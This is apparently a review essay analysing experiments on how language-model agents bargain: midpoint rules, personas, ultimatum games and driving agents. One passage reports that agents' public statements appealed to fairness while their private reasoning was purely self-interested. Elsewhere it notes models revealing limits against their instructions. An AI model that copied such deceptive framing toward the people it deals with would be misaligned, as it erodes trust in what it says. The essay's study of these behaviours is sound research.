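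*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) varied the opening offer as GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer opened in a third. The average price was lower when the buyer opened. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini also made moves that are hard to explain as strategy. One buyer kept lowering its bid after its first offer, moving away from a deal.

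### What happens when both sides split the difference

Bianchi and colleagues also found that each new offer in GPT-4's games tended to be close to the average of the last two, one from each side. They call this splitting the difference and note that people often haggle the same way. Their evidence is a strong correlation, which doesn't prove that the offers were exactly at the midpoint, because a player who moved a third of the way each time would also produce a strong correlation.

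Even so, an exact midpoint rule is useful to work through. Suppose the item costs the seller $1,000 and is worth $2,000 to the buyer, so a price of $1,500 splits the gain evenly. The seller names a price, the buyer makes a counter-offer, and from then on each side proposes the midpoint of the last two offers.

| Offer | Seller opens at $1,900 | Seller opens at $2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first offer | $1,100 | $1,100 |
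| Seller | $1,500 | $1,950 |
| Buyer | $1,300 | $1,525 |
| Seller | $1,400 | $1,738 |
| Buyer | $1,350 | $1,631 |
| Price they approach | $1,367 | $1,667 |
| Seller's surplus share | 37% | 67% |

The seller ends up with $300 more by asking for $900 more at the start. The buyer would never pay $2,800, so that opening is no evidence of a reasonable price, but the rule gives it the same weight as a serious offer.

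The buyer's opening counts for even more. From the buyer's first offer, the proposals move half of the gap towards the seller's opening, then a quarter of the gap back towards the buyer's, then an eighth towards the seller's, and so on, for a net move of a third of the gap. The price therefore approaches one third of the seller's opening plus two thirds of the buyer's, so whoever opens second has twice as much influence as whoever opens first. This might help explain why buyers did so well in NegotiationArena's sale game. If the seller opened at 60 and the buyer answered with 40, the rule would take the price towards 46.7 instead of 50. Bianchi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

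The two sides rarely move by equal amounts. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) includes a negotiation over an apartment in which the seller opens at $2,850 and the buyer at $1,530. The seller comes down by $100, and the buyer then goes up by $570. This raises the midpoint between their offers from $2,190 to $2,425, so the buyer would pay $235 more if they split the difference now than if they had done so after the opening offers.

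The best evidence that GPT-4 applied something like a midpoint rule, regardless of its own interests, comes from games in which Bianchi and colleagues raised the buyer's value to about ten times the seller's cost. A sensible buyer would accept the seller's price or ask for a lower one. As the buyer, GPT-4 countered with a higher price than the seller had asked for in 41% of these games, compared with 11% when the buyer's value was normal. Instructing it to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a requirement of negotiating, even when the seller had already offered a bargain.

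### People settle in the middle, and some models at the edge

A house sale is another test of whether language models generally split the difference. The seller's limit was $225,000, the buyer's was $235,000, and both sides knew the asking price of $240,000. People settled midway between the two limits. In late 2025, Shah and colleagues reported 100 negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, with each model playing both sides. The table shows the results when the two sides could talk freely. Results were very similar when they could exchange only numbers.

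| Negotiator | Median price | Seller's surplus share | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

None of the four models reached the middle, and two of them typically gave the buyer everything. One reason is that the sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

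Shah and colleagues also report that all four models anchored at $225,000 as the buyer, at the edge of the range, while people's anchors were close to the middle. Their formula defines the anchor as the center of a curve fitted to all of a player's offers, although they describe it as the opening offer. The formula's definition fits the data better. In the free-text talks, the human buyers' anchor was $230,500 and the sellers' was $229,500. If these were opening offers, the typical buyer would have started above the typical seller, leaving little to bargain over.

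The models' buyers may also have favored $225,000 because their prompts told them to aim for it. Shah and colleagues print the buyer prompts from a later part of the study, and these give the model $225,000 as its "target price." For the main experiment, they say that the prompts were similar to the ones people got, but not whether they named a target.

### Two measures of how a player concedes

The rigidity figures in the table come from the S-shaped curve

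y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round and y is the offer. The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again, which suits a player who holds out, makes most of its concessions in a short period and then holds out again. The number b is half of the total distance the player moves, a sets how abruptly it moves, c sets when, and d is the center.

Burstiness, written τ, is a multiplied by b after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. It measures how fast the player concedes at its fastest moment. The Concession-Rigidity Index (CRI) is

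CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

where T is the number of rounds. The fraction 1.32/|a| is the length, in rounds, of the steep part of the curve, where the player moves at two thirds of its top speed or more. A CRI near 1 means that the player made its concessions in one short burst. A CRI near 0 means that it moved steadily from start to finish.

GPT-4.1-mini as the buyer and GPT-4o-mini as the seller are at opposite ends of this scale. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer had a CRI of 0.008 in talks of about five rounds, so the steep part of its curve covered almost the whole negotiation. GPT-4o-mini's seller had a CRI of 0.74, so its steep part lasted only about 1.4 of 5.3 rounds. Shah and colleagues describe the buyer as over-compliant and the seller as more rigid than people.

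The prices suggest that these labels are nearly backwards. The "over-compliant" buyer paid $225,000, the best price it could hope for. Its burstiness was also the lowest of any player, at 0.18, so it probably made small, steady moves around a very good price. The "rigid" seller also ended at $225,000, the lowest price it could accept, so its concessions took it all the way to its limit. CRI measures the timing of concessions, not their size, so a high score doesn't show that a player conceded little.

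The curve also has four adjustable numbers, and a typical negotiation lasted only five or six rounds, so very different curves can fit the same offers about equally well.

Shah and colleagues then varied each side's bargaining strength, for example by giving the seller many interested buyers or a pressing need to sell. The stronger side should get a better price, but GPT-4.1-mini settled at a median of $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $235,000 and the strong one $226,300. When Shah and colleagues removed the description of the house and the prices of similar homes, GPT-4.1-mini's median fell to $225,000 in all six scenarios. Removing those details can't fully explain the drop, because the model also settled at $225,000 in the main experiment, which included them. Changes to the prompt moved the price more than changes in bargaining strength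 did.

### Do prices between models fit Rubinstein's formula?

Deng and colleagues report more favorable results for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They used Rubinstein's formula, in which the split depends on how patient each side is, to test whether two copies of the model bargain as if they had a fixed level of patience.

Both agents knew the seller's cost, which was always $1,000, and the buyer's value, which ranged from $1,000 to $2,900. Under the formula, the seller's percentage share of the surplus should stay the same as the buyer's value rises. The prompts did not mention discount factors. One version told both agents to be patient, and another told them that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. Both versions also called the agents aggressive, so their bargaining doesn't quite show how the models behave by default.

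Once the buyer's value reached $2,000, the seller's share was fairly stable, averaging about 63% between patient agents and 78% between impatient ones. When both sides are equally patient, Rubinstein's formula gives the first mover a share of 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. Deng and colleagues used this formula to infer a discount factor of 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the impatient ones.

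In theory, impatience on both sides helps whoever makes the first offer. The results match that direction, as the seller's share rose when both agents were in a hurry. The theory also predicts a stable share, which the results could have contradicted.

The discount factors are weaker evidence because Deng and colleagues calculated them from the results, and any stable share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some discount factor. A share of 70%, for example, would have given 0.43 and fitted just as well. The estimates also come only from the half of the data where the share was stable.

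Simpler rules can also produce a stable share. Suppose the buyer's value is $2,000 and the seller's cost is $1,000. The seller opens at $2,000 and the buyer answers with $1,500. If the seller proposes the midpoint and the buyer accepts, the price is $1,750 and the seller's share of the surplus is 75%. If they instead go on to settle at the midpoint between $1,500 and $1,750, the price is $1,625 and the share is 62.5%. Both shares are close to what Deng and colleagues found, and they stay the same for any size of surplus as long as the openings scale with it. The agents would only need to stop sooner when told to hurry. Gemini may not have bargained this way, but the fit can't be used to distinguish a model that weighs the cost of delay from one that splits differences and stops early.

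A stronger test is to state the discount factors in advance and check whether the split follows from them. Liang and Xu did this in their quantity-and-payment game. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40%. With the two factors swapped, theory predicted about 91% and the models' buyers got 71%. Patience therefore helped, but it raised the buyer's share by only 31 percentage points, compared with about 78 in theory. Going first made almost no difference, with buyers getting 54% when they opened and 53% when they didn't. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory.

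People's bargaining follows the same general pattern. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an earlier analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations found that more patient buyers paid less. A model that learned from human haggling could pick this up without calculating anything like Rubinstein's solution.

### The same games in other languages

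In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a negotiation affects it, which in theory it should not. They ran NegotiationArena's games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, pairing GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku in every order. Each pairing played 30 games, for a total of 360 ultimatum games in each language. The rules stayed in English, but in the Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi games a short instruction told the model to speak and bargain only in that language. The English games had no such instruction.

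| Language | First offer to Player 2, out of 100 | Accepted by Player 2 | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% | 63.3 | 33.4 |

First offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in any other language. Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and negotiations in all three Indian languages ran about half a turn longer. The main differences also appeared when Sinha and colleagues reworded the instruction or wrote it in the target language, so one particular phrase probably doesn't explain them.

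The drop in the acceptance rate probably overstates how many deals fell through, because the rate counts only offers that Player 2 accepted, and Player 1 could also accept a counter-offer. If every deal divided all 100 units and every failure paid nothing, the payoffs in the table would mean that about 98% of English games and 94% of Gujarati games ended in a deal.

Final payoffs did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages. The lower opening offers in Punjabi therefore gained Player 1 little, if anything, which is evidence against the opening offer alone deciding the result. Oddly, in all four languages Player 2 ended up with less on average than Player 1 had first offered, so counter-offers don't seem to have helped Player 2. Sinha and colleagues do not explain this.

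In the sale game, Punjabi again made the talks longer, but language had no significant effect on the price. Sellers got between 36% and 41% of the surplus on average, but their gains varied widely. In the English games, the standard deviation of the seller's gain was 12.4 on a surplus of 20. It could not have been higher than 9.6 if every price had been between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, so some models must have agreed to deals that lost them money.

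### How do models end up near the middle?

Fairness probably doesn't explain most of these sales, because neither side had access to the other's limit. Without both limits, a model can't aim for the middle of the surplus. It can only calculate the midpoint between the two offers.

Deng and colleagues' results show no sign that agents get closer to the fair price when they could work it out exactly. When neither agent knew the other's limit, prices were on average within 8.7% of the surplus from an even split. When both agents knew both limits, the patient agents' deals were 13% away from the fair price, in the seller's favor. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different ranges of values.

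The models' private reasoning doesn't suggest much concern for fairness either. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' ultimatum games, GPT-4 called an offer of half the money very generous and accepted it on the grounds that a better one was unlikely. Liang and Xu used another language model to compare their agents' public statements with their private reasoning. In 56.5% of turns, it found an appeal to fairness in the statement but purely self-interested reasoning. They treat this figure as exploratory because no human checked the labels.

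A mechanical rule explains GPT-4's behavior better, especially its habit of bidding above the seller's price, but it doesn't explain the newer models as well. In Liang and Xu's game, buyers' average share of the surplus ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Qwen3-Max, although the overall average was close to even at 53.5%. Shah and colleagues' four models also ended up below the middle, two of them at the very edge.

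The middle therefore seems to depend largely on the opening offers. If the seller starts about as far above the fair price as the buyer starts below it, and both concede at a similar pace, they will finish near an even split even if neither is aiming for one. A direct test would keep both limits fixed, randomize the opening offers, and check whether the model's next offer follows the midpoint of the offers or the midpoint of the surplus. The camera experiment comes closest to this, but its two starting prices were only $30 apart.

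## What happens to the split when the opponent demands more?

A tough demand raises a player's average payoff only if the other side accepts it often enough. Suppose a player in a $100 game can always get an even split. If it instead demands d dollars and doesn't back down, it earns d times the agreement rate on average, which is more than the sure $50 only if the agreement rate is above 50/d.

A player facing a demand for $80 out of $100 gets $20 by giving in. Holding out for half earns $50 if the opponent backs down and nothing if it doesn't. On average, holding out pays more when the chance of the opponent backing down is above 20/50, or 40%.

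| Demand | Agreement rate the demand needs to beat a sure $50 | Chance of the opponent backing down that makes holding out worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 83% | 80% |
| $70 | 71% | 60% |
| $80 | 62.5% | 40% |
| $90 | 56% | 20% |

An opponent who demands more can tolerate more failed talks, but also gives the other side less reason to accept. A demand for $90 leaves the other side so little that refusing is justified if there is even a one-in-five chance that the opponent will back down.

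When one side makes a tough demand, the other side may concede, the two may fail to reach a deal, or the tough side may come down to about half. Average payoffs can hide which of these happened. A player who averages $50 when splitting $100 might have settled every game at half, or might have taken $80 in five games out of eight and got nothing in the other three. Its opponent averages $50 in the first case and $12.50 in the second.

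### A cunning GPT-4 and a desperate one

Bianchi and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4 in early 2024, using their version of the ultimatum game that allows counter-offers. Player 1, who starts with the $100, was always an ordinary GPT-4. Player 2 was a second copy with one of three prompts. One had no persona, one told the model to be "cunning and sly" and to insult and humiliate its opponent, and one told it to fake desperation and beg. Each pairing played 80 games.

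Without a persona, Player 2 almost never got more than $50. With the cunning persona, it got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was only about $49, much the same as without the persona. The win rate leaves out ties, and failed talks count as ties because both sides get nothing. The cunning player's payoffs fell into two groups, good deals and zeros.

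As a hypothetical example, suppose that 56 of the 80 games had ended in a deal and that the cunning player had averaged $70 in those. Over all 80 games, it would have averaged $49 and the ordinary GPT-4 would have averaged $21. Whatever the actual figures, if more talks fail and one side's average stays the same, the other side's average has to fall. The cunning persona therefore gained its user nothing on average but cost the opponent money.

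It isn't clear whether the demands or the insults ended the talks, because the prompt asked for both. The prompt also didn't specify how much to demand. Bianchi and colleagues note that anger works similarly between people, where it can be profitable but is very risky.

The desperate persona also won more often, and it did raise the average payoff. Bianchi and colleagues put the gain at 20% against standard GPT-4, and they report similar patterns in their sale game. Begging doesn't change the rules or what a player loses if the talks fail, so GPT-4 was giving up money to an opponent with no extra bargaining power. A test against only aggressive opponents would have missed this weakness.

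### Greedy against fair

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games, telling each player to adopt a greedy, fair or selfless persona. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 played all nine pairings of proposer and responder, with the same model on both sides.

The proposer suggests how to split $10, and the responder can only accept or reject. After a rejection, the proposer makes another offer, for up to five rounds. If the responder rejects all five offers, both get nothing. Neither player loses money by waiting, so in theory the proposer can hold out until the fifth round and keep nearly everything.

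The prompts led the players to depart from that theory. They told both sides to be very consistent with their persona and reminded them that they would get nothing if they failed to reach a deal. Some versions also asked the model to reason first, either step by step or by working out what it or the other side believed, wanted and intended.

Greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy for 896 of their 899 opening offers. The next table shows their average earnings per game against fair responders, calculated from the payoffs that Yadav and colleagues list for the four versions with reasoning. When both sides were fair, they always agreed and split the money almost exactly in half, so a greedy proposer did better than a fair one only if it averaged more than about $5.

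| Model | Deals closed | Greedy proposer's average | Fair responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 100% | $5.51 | $4.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | $5.26 | $4.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 80% | $4.75 | $3.25 |
| o3-mini | 75% | $4.50 | $3.00 |

With the GPT-4o and Llama models, greedy proposers gained a little from fair responders. They lowered their demands enough to close nearly every deal, at about 55–45 for the GPT-4o models and 53–47 for the Llama models.

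More talks collapsed with o3-mini and DeepSeek. The greedy side got about 60% of the money in the deals it closed. At that share, it had to reach agreement in more than 83% of games to earn more than a guaranteed even split. Neither model agreed that often, so their greedy proposers averaged less than $5. With only 40 games per model, that shortfall could be due to chance. The fair responders lost much more, at $1.75 a game for DeepSeek and $2 for o3-mini.

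Across all six models, a greedy proposer averaged $5.13 against a fair responder, 13 cents more than it would have got by being fair. This small gain depends on how the prompts are worded. When Yadav and colleagues had another model rewrite GPT-4o's prompts, the greedy proposer's payoff changed by about 3% of the money against a fair responder and about 6% against a selfless one.

Yadav and colleagues report that greedy proposers settled for 60–64% on average, though the payoffs they list for games against fair responders imply about 56% of the money in closed deals. They count this as falling short of the greedy persona, which they expected to take at least 70%. But they set that standard for the opening offer. The final split also depends on whether the responder accepts that offer, so a proposer could follow its persona and still end up with less.

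### When the responder is the greedy one

Suppose a fair proposer offers half and the responder wants more. This is closer to the position of an agent that makes a reasonable offer and meets a hardball opponent, although this opponent can only keep refusing and can't make counter-offers.

| Model | Deals closed | Greedy responder's average | Fair proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 86% | $4.89 | $3.73 |
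| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | about 70% | $4.15 | about $2.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 100% | $5.09 | $4.91 |
| o3-mini | 100% | $5.10 | $4.90 |

DeepSeek and o3-mini, whose talks had collapsed most often when the proposer was greedy, kept about half the money and closed every deal when the responder was greedy. The GPT-4o models conceded, and one of them also failed to reach a deal in more than a quarter of its talks. Greedy responders facing the GPT-4o models got 57% of the money when the two sides agreed, so they would have needed to agree 88% of the time to do better than a guaranteed half. On average, the Llamas gave up slightly more in each deal than the GPT-4o models and lost more deals.

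With every model, the greedy responder cost the fair proposer money on average, but it didn't always earn more itself. With DeepSeek and o3-mini, it gained about 10 cents a game. The combined figures for the two GPT-4o models, and for the two Llama models, hide large differences. Greed paid off for one GPT-4o model, whose responders closed every deal and averaged $5.89, but hurt the other, whose responders averaged $3.90. It also paid off for one Llama model, whose responders averaged $5.70, and hurt the other, whose responders averaged about $2.60.

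When the proposer was also greedy, DeepSeek's greedy responders accepted an average of 26% of the sum, usually in the first or second round. Fair responders got 41% in the deals they closed with the same greedy proposers. A fifth of the fair responders' games ended without a deal, but they still earned $3.25 a game, compared with $2.58 for the greedy responders.

Telling a model to be greedy doesn't necessarily make it bargain hard. Players who want as much money as possible have a reason to accept a poor offer, because refusing may leave them with nothing. This seemed to be GPT-4's strategy when it accepted almost any offer in a single-round game. A fair persona gives the model a standard for refusing low offers, which may be why the fair responders did better, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

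### Should both sides be greedy?

The best persona for one side depends on what the other side uses. Researchers can find stable combinations by pairing every strategy with every other and recording the average payoffs. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues do this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* for agents that divide a set of items. They treat each agent as a single strategy, estimate a "meta-game" in which the players choose between agents, and look for its equilibria. In their game, each side has its own values for the items, so a good trade can benefit both. The method also works for a fixed sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

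Applying it to the GPT-4o models' games gives the table below. Each cell shows the proposer's average, then the responder's, again using the versions with reasoning.

| | Greedy responder | Fair responder |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy proposer | $5.31, $4.69 | $5.51, $4.49 |
| Fair proposer | $3.73, $4.89 | $5.06, $4.94 |

The proposer earns more by being greedy whichever responder it meets. Against a greedy proposer, the responder also earns more by being greedy ($4.69 instead of $4.49), so the only equilibrium is for both to be greedy. But the responder's 20-cent gain could be due to chance. Against a greedy responder, the proposer gains much more by being greedy instead of fair, $1.58, because fair proposers lost 11 of 80 deals and gave away more than half of the money in the rest.

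Two greedy GPT-4o agents split the sum about 53–47, close to what two fair agents would agree on, and none of their talks failed. But the greedy pair took about four rounds to agree, while the fair pair usually took one. An observer who saw only the final deals would miss this difference and might think the greedy agents cared about fairness. The sum didn't shrink with delay here. If it had shrunk by 10% each round, a deal in round four would have been worth 27% less than the same deal in round one.

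The reasoning prompt can also change the split. When one of the two GPT-4o models played both sides and reasoned step by step, its greedy proposers took 71% against greedy responders. They took 48% when the prompt asked each side to think through its own aims and its opponent's. Each figure comes from only ten games. Yadav and colleagues also tested whether reasoning prompts changed how closely the models matched human norms, and most of the effects were no longer statistically significant once they accounted for repeated games in the same setting.

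### Newer models and the last round

In the October 2026 version of the paper, Yadav and colleagues also report results for four newer models, including GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model. They ran 10 games in each setting, again with the same model on both sides. The table shows the greedy proposer's share of the money in closed deals. Each cell gives the share without added reasoning first, then the share with the prompt that asks the model to think through both sides' aims.

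| Model | Against a fair responder | Against a greedy responder | Against a selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50%, 51% | 50%, 49% | 85%, 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50%, 50% | 47%, 48% | 80%, 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 90%, 89% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74%, 56% | 83%, 66% | 67%, 78% |

The three larger models closed every deal in the table, and their fair responders got about half every time. Claude Opus 4.8 opened by proposing to keep at least 70%, according to Yadav and colleagues' measurements. The even split that they describe it proposing to fair and greedy responders was its final offer. The offers that the fair responder rejected differed from half by $2.50 on average, so the proposer had tried to keep about $7.50. The games lasted five rounds, so the responder refused four times before the proposer came down to $5 in the last round.

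In theory, the proposer is strongest in that round, because the responder can only take the offer or get nothing. But asking for $7.50 again would have paid more on average than a sure $5 only if the chance of acceptance was above two thirds. After four refusals from a responder that was sticking to a fair split, a proposer could reasonably expect a lower chance.

These games don't show whether the responder would have refused a fifth time, because the greedy side backed down first. If it had kept asking for $7.50 to the end, the responder would have had to choose between a bad deal and nothing.

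The proposer's share depended heavily on the responder's persona. With the same greedy prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 settled for half against a fair responder but took about 90% from a selfless one in the first round. This suggests that the instructions people give their own negotiating agent may matter at least as much as how aggressive the opponent is. An agent told to be accommodating could give away most of the sum to an opponent that would have settled for half against a fair agent.

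In some models, added reasoning reduced the share that greedy proposers took from selfless responders. Gemini's proposer took 85% without it and 55% with it, and the share taken by GPT-5.2's proposer also fell sharply. With added reasoning, Gemini's selfless responders rejected low offers that their persona should have led them to accept. But Claude Opus 4.8's result barely changed, and GPT-5.4 nano's proposer took a larger share with added reasoning.

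Yadav and colleagues gave every model a persona, so the even splits come from agents instructed to be fair or greedy. An agent told only to get a good deal might hold out less firmly, or more firmly. Because each model played only against itself, the results don't show what a greedy Claude would get from a fair Gemini.

### Concession or confusion?

GPT-5.4 nano conceded the most. Without added reasoning, its fair responders accepted 26% of the money on average, in about three rounds. Its greedy responders were again easier to exploit than the fair ones, accepting less than 18% and losing a fifth of their deals.

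Some of these concessions look more like mistakes than giving in to pressure. The greedy responders accepted $1.75 on average after rejecting offers that averaged $2.18. When a greedy responder faced a selfless proposer, only 3 of 10 games ended in a deal, and the responder got nothing in all three. Nearly all the offers it rejected in those games would have given it about 60% or more. The model may have confused its own share with the proposer's, which would also make its concessions to greedy proposers harder to interpret.

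Negotiations can also last longer because an offer is too generous. Without added reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's selfless proposer offered a fair responder the entire $10. The responder kept refusing, presumably because the split wasn't even, and games lasted an average of 4.6 rounds before it accepted all of the money. That was nearly as long as games with a greedy proposer, even though neither side asked for more than half.

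## Do models answer toughness with toughness?

A negotiator playing tit-for-tat answers concessions with concessions and toughness with toughness. They can do this within one negotiation, by matching the size of the opponent's last concession, or across a series of negotiations, by rewarding an opponent who was reasonable last time and punishing one who wasn't. A model might do one without the other, so researchers have to test them separately.

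### How to recognize tit-for-tat

Suppose a seller drops its price by $10 and the buyer then raises its bid by $10. To find out whether the buyer is matching the seller or following a fixed schedule, an experimenter can replay the negotiation up to the seller's move and randomly choose whether the seller drops its price by $0, $10 or $20. A tit-for-tat buyer would raise its bid by the same amount as the seller's drop, while a buyer on a fixed schedule would raise it by $10 every time. A buyer looking for the lowest price the seller will take would raise its bid most when the seller holds its price and least when the seller makes the largest drop.

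Researchers usually study reward and punishment across rounds with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has GPT-5.2 and three other models play ten rounds against each of four fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, one plays tit-for-tat and one chooses at random. The random opponent is the most useful here because its moves don't depend on what the model did. If the model cooperates more often after this opponent cooperates than after this opponent defects, the opponent's move is the likely reason. A tit-for-tat opponent is harder to learn from because it copies the model's previous move, so a model that kept repeating itself would appear to be reciprocating.

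Games between two cooperative models reveal even less. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents mostly either cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat. Those two strategies produce the same moves as long as nobody defects.

### Tit-for-tat against a fixed demand for $70

Suppose a tit-for-tat player plays ten rounds of the demand game against an opponent who always demands $70, with a new $100 to divide each round. The tit-for-tat player opens at $50 and then copies the opponent's last demand, so the demands add up to $120 in round one and $140 in every later round. Both totals are over $100, so neither side earns anything.

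A player who gives way by asking for $30 earns $300 over the ten rounds, while the opponent earns $700. Tit-for-tat prevents this exploitation, but the player gives up that $300. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how soon the opponent backs down. The table shows what a player earns if the opponent demands $70 for a while and then switches to $50 for good.

| Rounds at $70 | Tit-for-tat | Always asks for $50 | Always asks for $30 |
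|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $450 | $300 |
| 2 | $350 | $400 | $300 |
| 3 | $300 | $350 | $300 |
| 5 | $200 | $250 | $300 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | $300 |

Tit-for-tat beats giving way only if the opponent backs down within two rounds. If the opponent backs down at any point, tit-for-tat does worse than asking for half, because it is still demanding $70 in the round when the opponent first asks for $50. Demanding $50 already denies the opponent its $70, so demanding $70 adds no further punishment.

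Copying also makes mistakes expensive. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been splitting the money evenly and one of them demands $70 by accident in round three. In round four the other player copies the $70 while the first returns to $50, and in round five they swap again. From round three onwards their demands add up to $120 each round, so each player ends up with $100 instead of $500. A player who ignored a single high demand would avoid most of this loss.

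### Plans that reward refusal

Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write bargaining plans and then follow them. Each simulation was five rounds of the ultimatum game, with a new dollar to split each round. The proposer and the receiver were each either fair or greedy, and each of the four pairings ran ten times. In one setup, a single model wrote both players' plans and then simulated the whole game. In the other, each player was a separate agent that was not told the other's character.

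One fair proposer planned to offer $0.50, add $0.10 after a refusal, and drop to $0.40 if the receiver accepted several offers in a row. After three acceptances, it cut its offer to $0.40 as planned, and it kept the offer there when the receiver accepted again.

This plan responds to the opponent in the opposite direction from tit-for-tat, offering more to a tough receiver and less to an easygoing one. The proposer is searching for the lowest share the receiver will accept. A greedy proposer's plan worked similarly, starting at $0.10 and adding $0.05 after each refusal. If that proposer held its offer after an acceptance, a receiver who accepted everything would collect $0.50 over the five rounds. Refusing the first one or two offers would raise the total to $0.60, but refusing the first four would cut it to $0.30.

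Some receivers also planned to lower their minimums. A fair receiver with a minimum of $0.40 would consider lowering it to $0.30 if it had no acceptable offer by the final round. A greedy receiver planned to lower its minimum gradually if offers stayed low, and to go down to $0.15 at the end, when it would have no later offers to influence.

When each player was a separate agent, Sreedhar and Chilton found no mistakes in following the plans, in 40 games with each model. When one model played both sides, they counted such mistakes in 9 of 40 games with GPT-3.5 and 5 of 40 with GPT-4. (The paper's introduction puts the number for one of the single-model setups at 1 in 40, which does not match its results.)

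The plans themselves were a bigger problem. When a single GPT-4 wrote the plans for both sides, only 52.5% of proposers' plans covered every situation that could arise. For example, the greedy plan that started at $0.10 had no instructions for what to do if the receiver accepted. Receivers' plans were nearly always complete, but some did not suit the assigned character, such as a plan that let a greedy receiver take less than half.

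GPT-4 could follow a conditional plan when the prompt asked it to write one first, but these results don't show whether it would adjust its offers this way unprompted. Sreedhar and Chilton don't report how many plans called for a higher offer after a refusal, though they expected human proposers to raise their offers after one.

### How driving agents respond to pressure

The ultimatum plans responded only to acceptance and refusal. In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and Li's *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* examined how agents respond to each other's words as well. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and they bargained over shares of the same road. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model.

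The agents bargained for up to five rounds, taking turns in each to claim a share of the road and send a message. They had a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each extra round reduced the value of the outcome by 10%. If the talks failed, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic, so they had less to lose than in an ultimatum game. Some agents were told to be aggressive and others to be fair.

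Zhou and colleagues sorted the messages into six classes. Four of them matter most here:

- Acknowledge: the agent recognizes that the opponent has a valid point or need.
- Dismiss: it calls the opponent's position or reasoning wrong or unreasonable.
- Push: it tells the opponent to change its position, for example by lowering its claim.
- Threat: it says it will make things worse for the opponent unless the opponent gives way, as in "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further."

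The other two are Evidence, where an agent gives reasons for its own claim, and Ignore. The next table shows what agents did with their own claims immediately after the opponent dismissed or pushed them. The last column combines unchanged claims with first claims, which have no earlier claim to compare with.

| Opponent's message | How the talks ended | Lower claim | Higher claim | Held or first claim |
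|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Deal | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Dismiss | No deal | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Push | Deal | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Push | No deal | 24% | 67% | 9% |

Agents rarely held their position. In talks that failed, they usually answered pressure by claiming more. Threats were too rare to show a reliable pattern. Agents most often answered an acknowledgment with another acknowledgment in talks that ended in a deal (40%), and with a push in talks that failed (49%).

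The agents' tone was a poor predictor of whether they would agree. They answered a push with another push about as often in successful talks (43%) as in failed ones (42%). The successful and failed talks differed in whether the agents also lowered their claims.

### Does escalation cause the failures?

Zhou and colleagues define conflict escalation as a push or a dismissal followed by a higher claim from the other side. It occurred in all 330 failed talks but in only 20 of the 750 that ended in a deal. They caution that failed talks had more rounds in which escalation could happen, and their counts suggest that the extra rounds account for much of the gap.

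The experiment produced 4,958 turns. Each failed negotiation ran for ten turns, which leaves 1,658 turns for the 750 deals, or about 2.2 each. At least 671 of the deals must therefore have come in the first round, before either agent had a previous claim to raise. At most 79 took longer, so escalation occurred in at least a quarter of those. The table's figures for successful talks come mostly from this small group.

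The table alone can't show whether agents play tit-for-tat, because an agent can push while lowering its own claim. A proper test would compare each change in an agent's claim with the opponent's last change, which is possible for the two negotiations that Zhou and colleagues print in full. The numbers below are percentages of the road.

| Round | Deal: human drivers | Deal: self-driving cars | Deadlock: self-driving cars | Deadlock: human drivers |
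|---|---|---|---|---|
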